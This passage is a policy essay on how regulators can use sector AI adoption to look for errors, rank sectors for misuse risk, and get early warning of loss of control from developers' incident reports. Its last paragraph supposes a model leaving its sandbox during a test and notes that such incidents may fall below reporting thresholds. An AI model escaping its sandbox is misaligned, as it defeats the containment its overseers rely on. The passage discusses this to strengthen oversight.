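A regulator can use the adoption order to decide where to look for errors, if it also estimates the stakes. It would learn more by asking hospitals how many doses AI now suggests, and how often staff overrule it, than by asking whether they use AI. If one sector is two years behind another, its regulator also has about two years to study the leader's accidents. This works best when the two sectors do similar work, as insurers and banks do, whereas a hospital will probably learn very little from a law firm's mistakes with AI.

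Late adoption of AI is no evidence that a sector is safe from attack. To reduce misuse risks, a regulator would do better to rank sectors by how well they can find and repair weaknesses, and to start with small organisations that have no technical staff. Checking the suppliers of shared software also makes sense, since one repair there can protect customers in every sector.

Sector surveys can't give early warning of loss of control, so it has to come from developers. The signs OpenAI saw in late May show that a warning can exist weeks before the harm. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that AI companies publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development, and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules. The EU's Act and a California law already require developers to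 report certain incidents, but TIME notes that only the most serious ones meet the threshold. If a model left its sandbox during a test and harmed nobody, the developer might not have to report it, although that is the incident a regulator would most want to hear about early.
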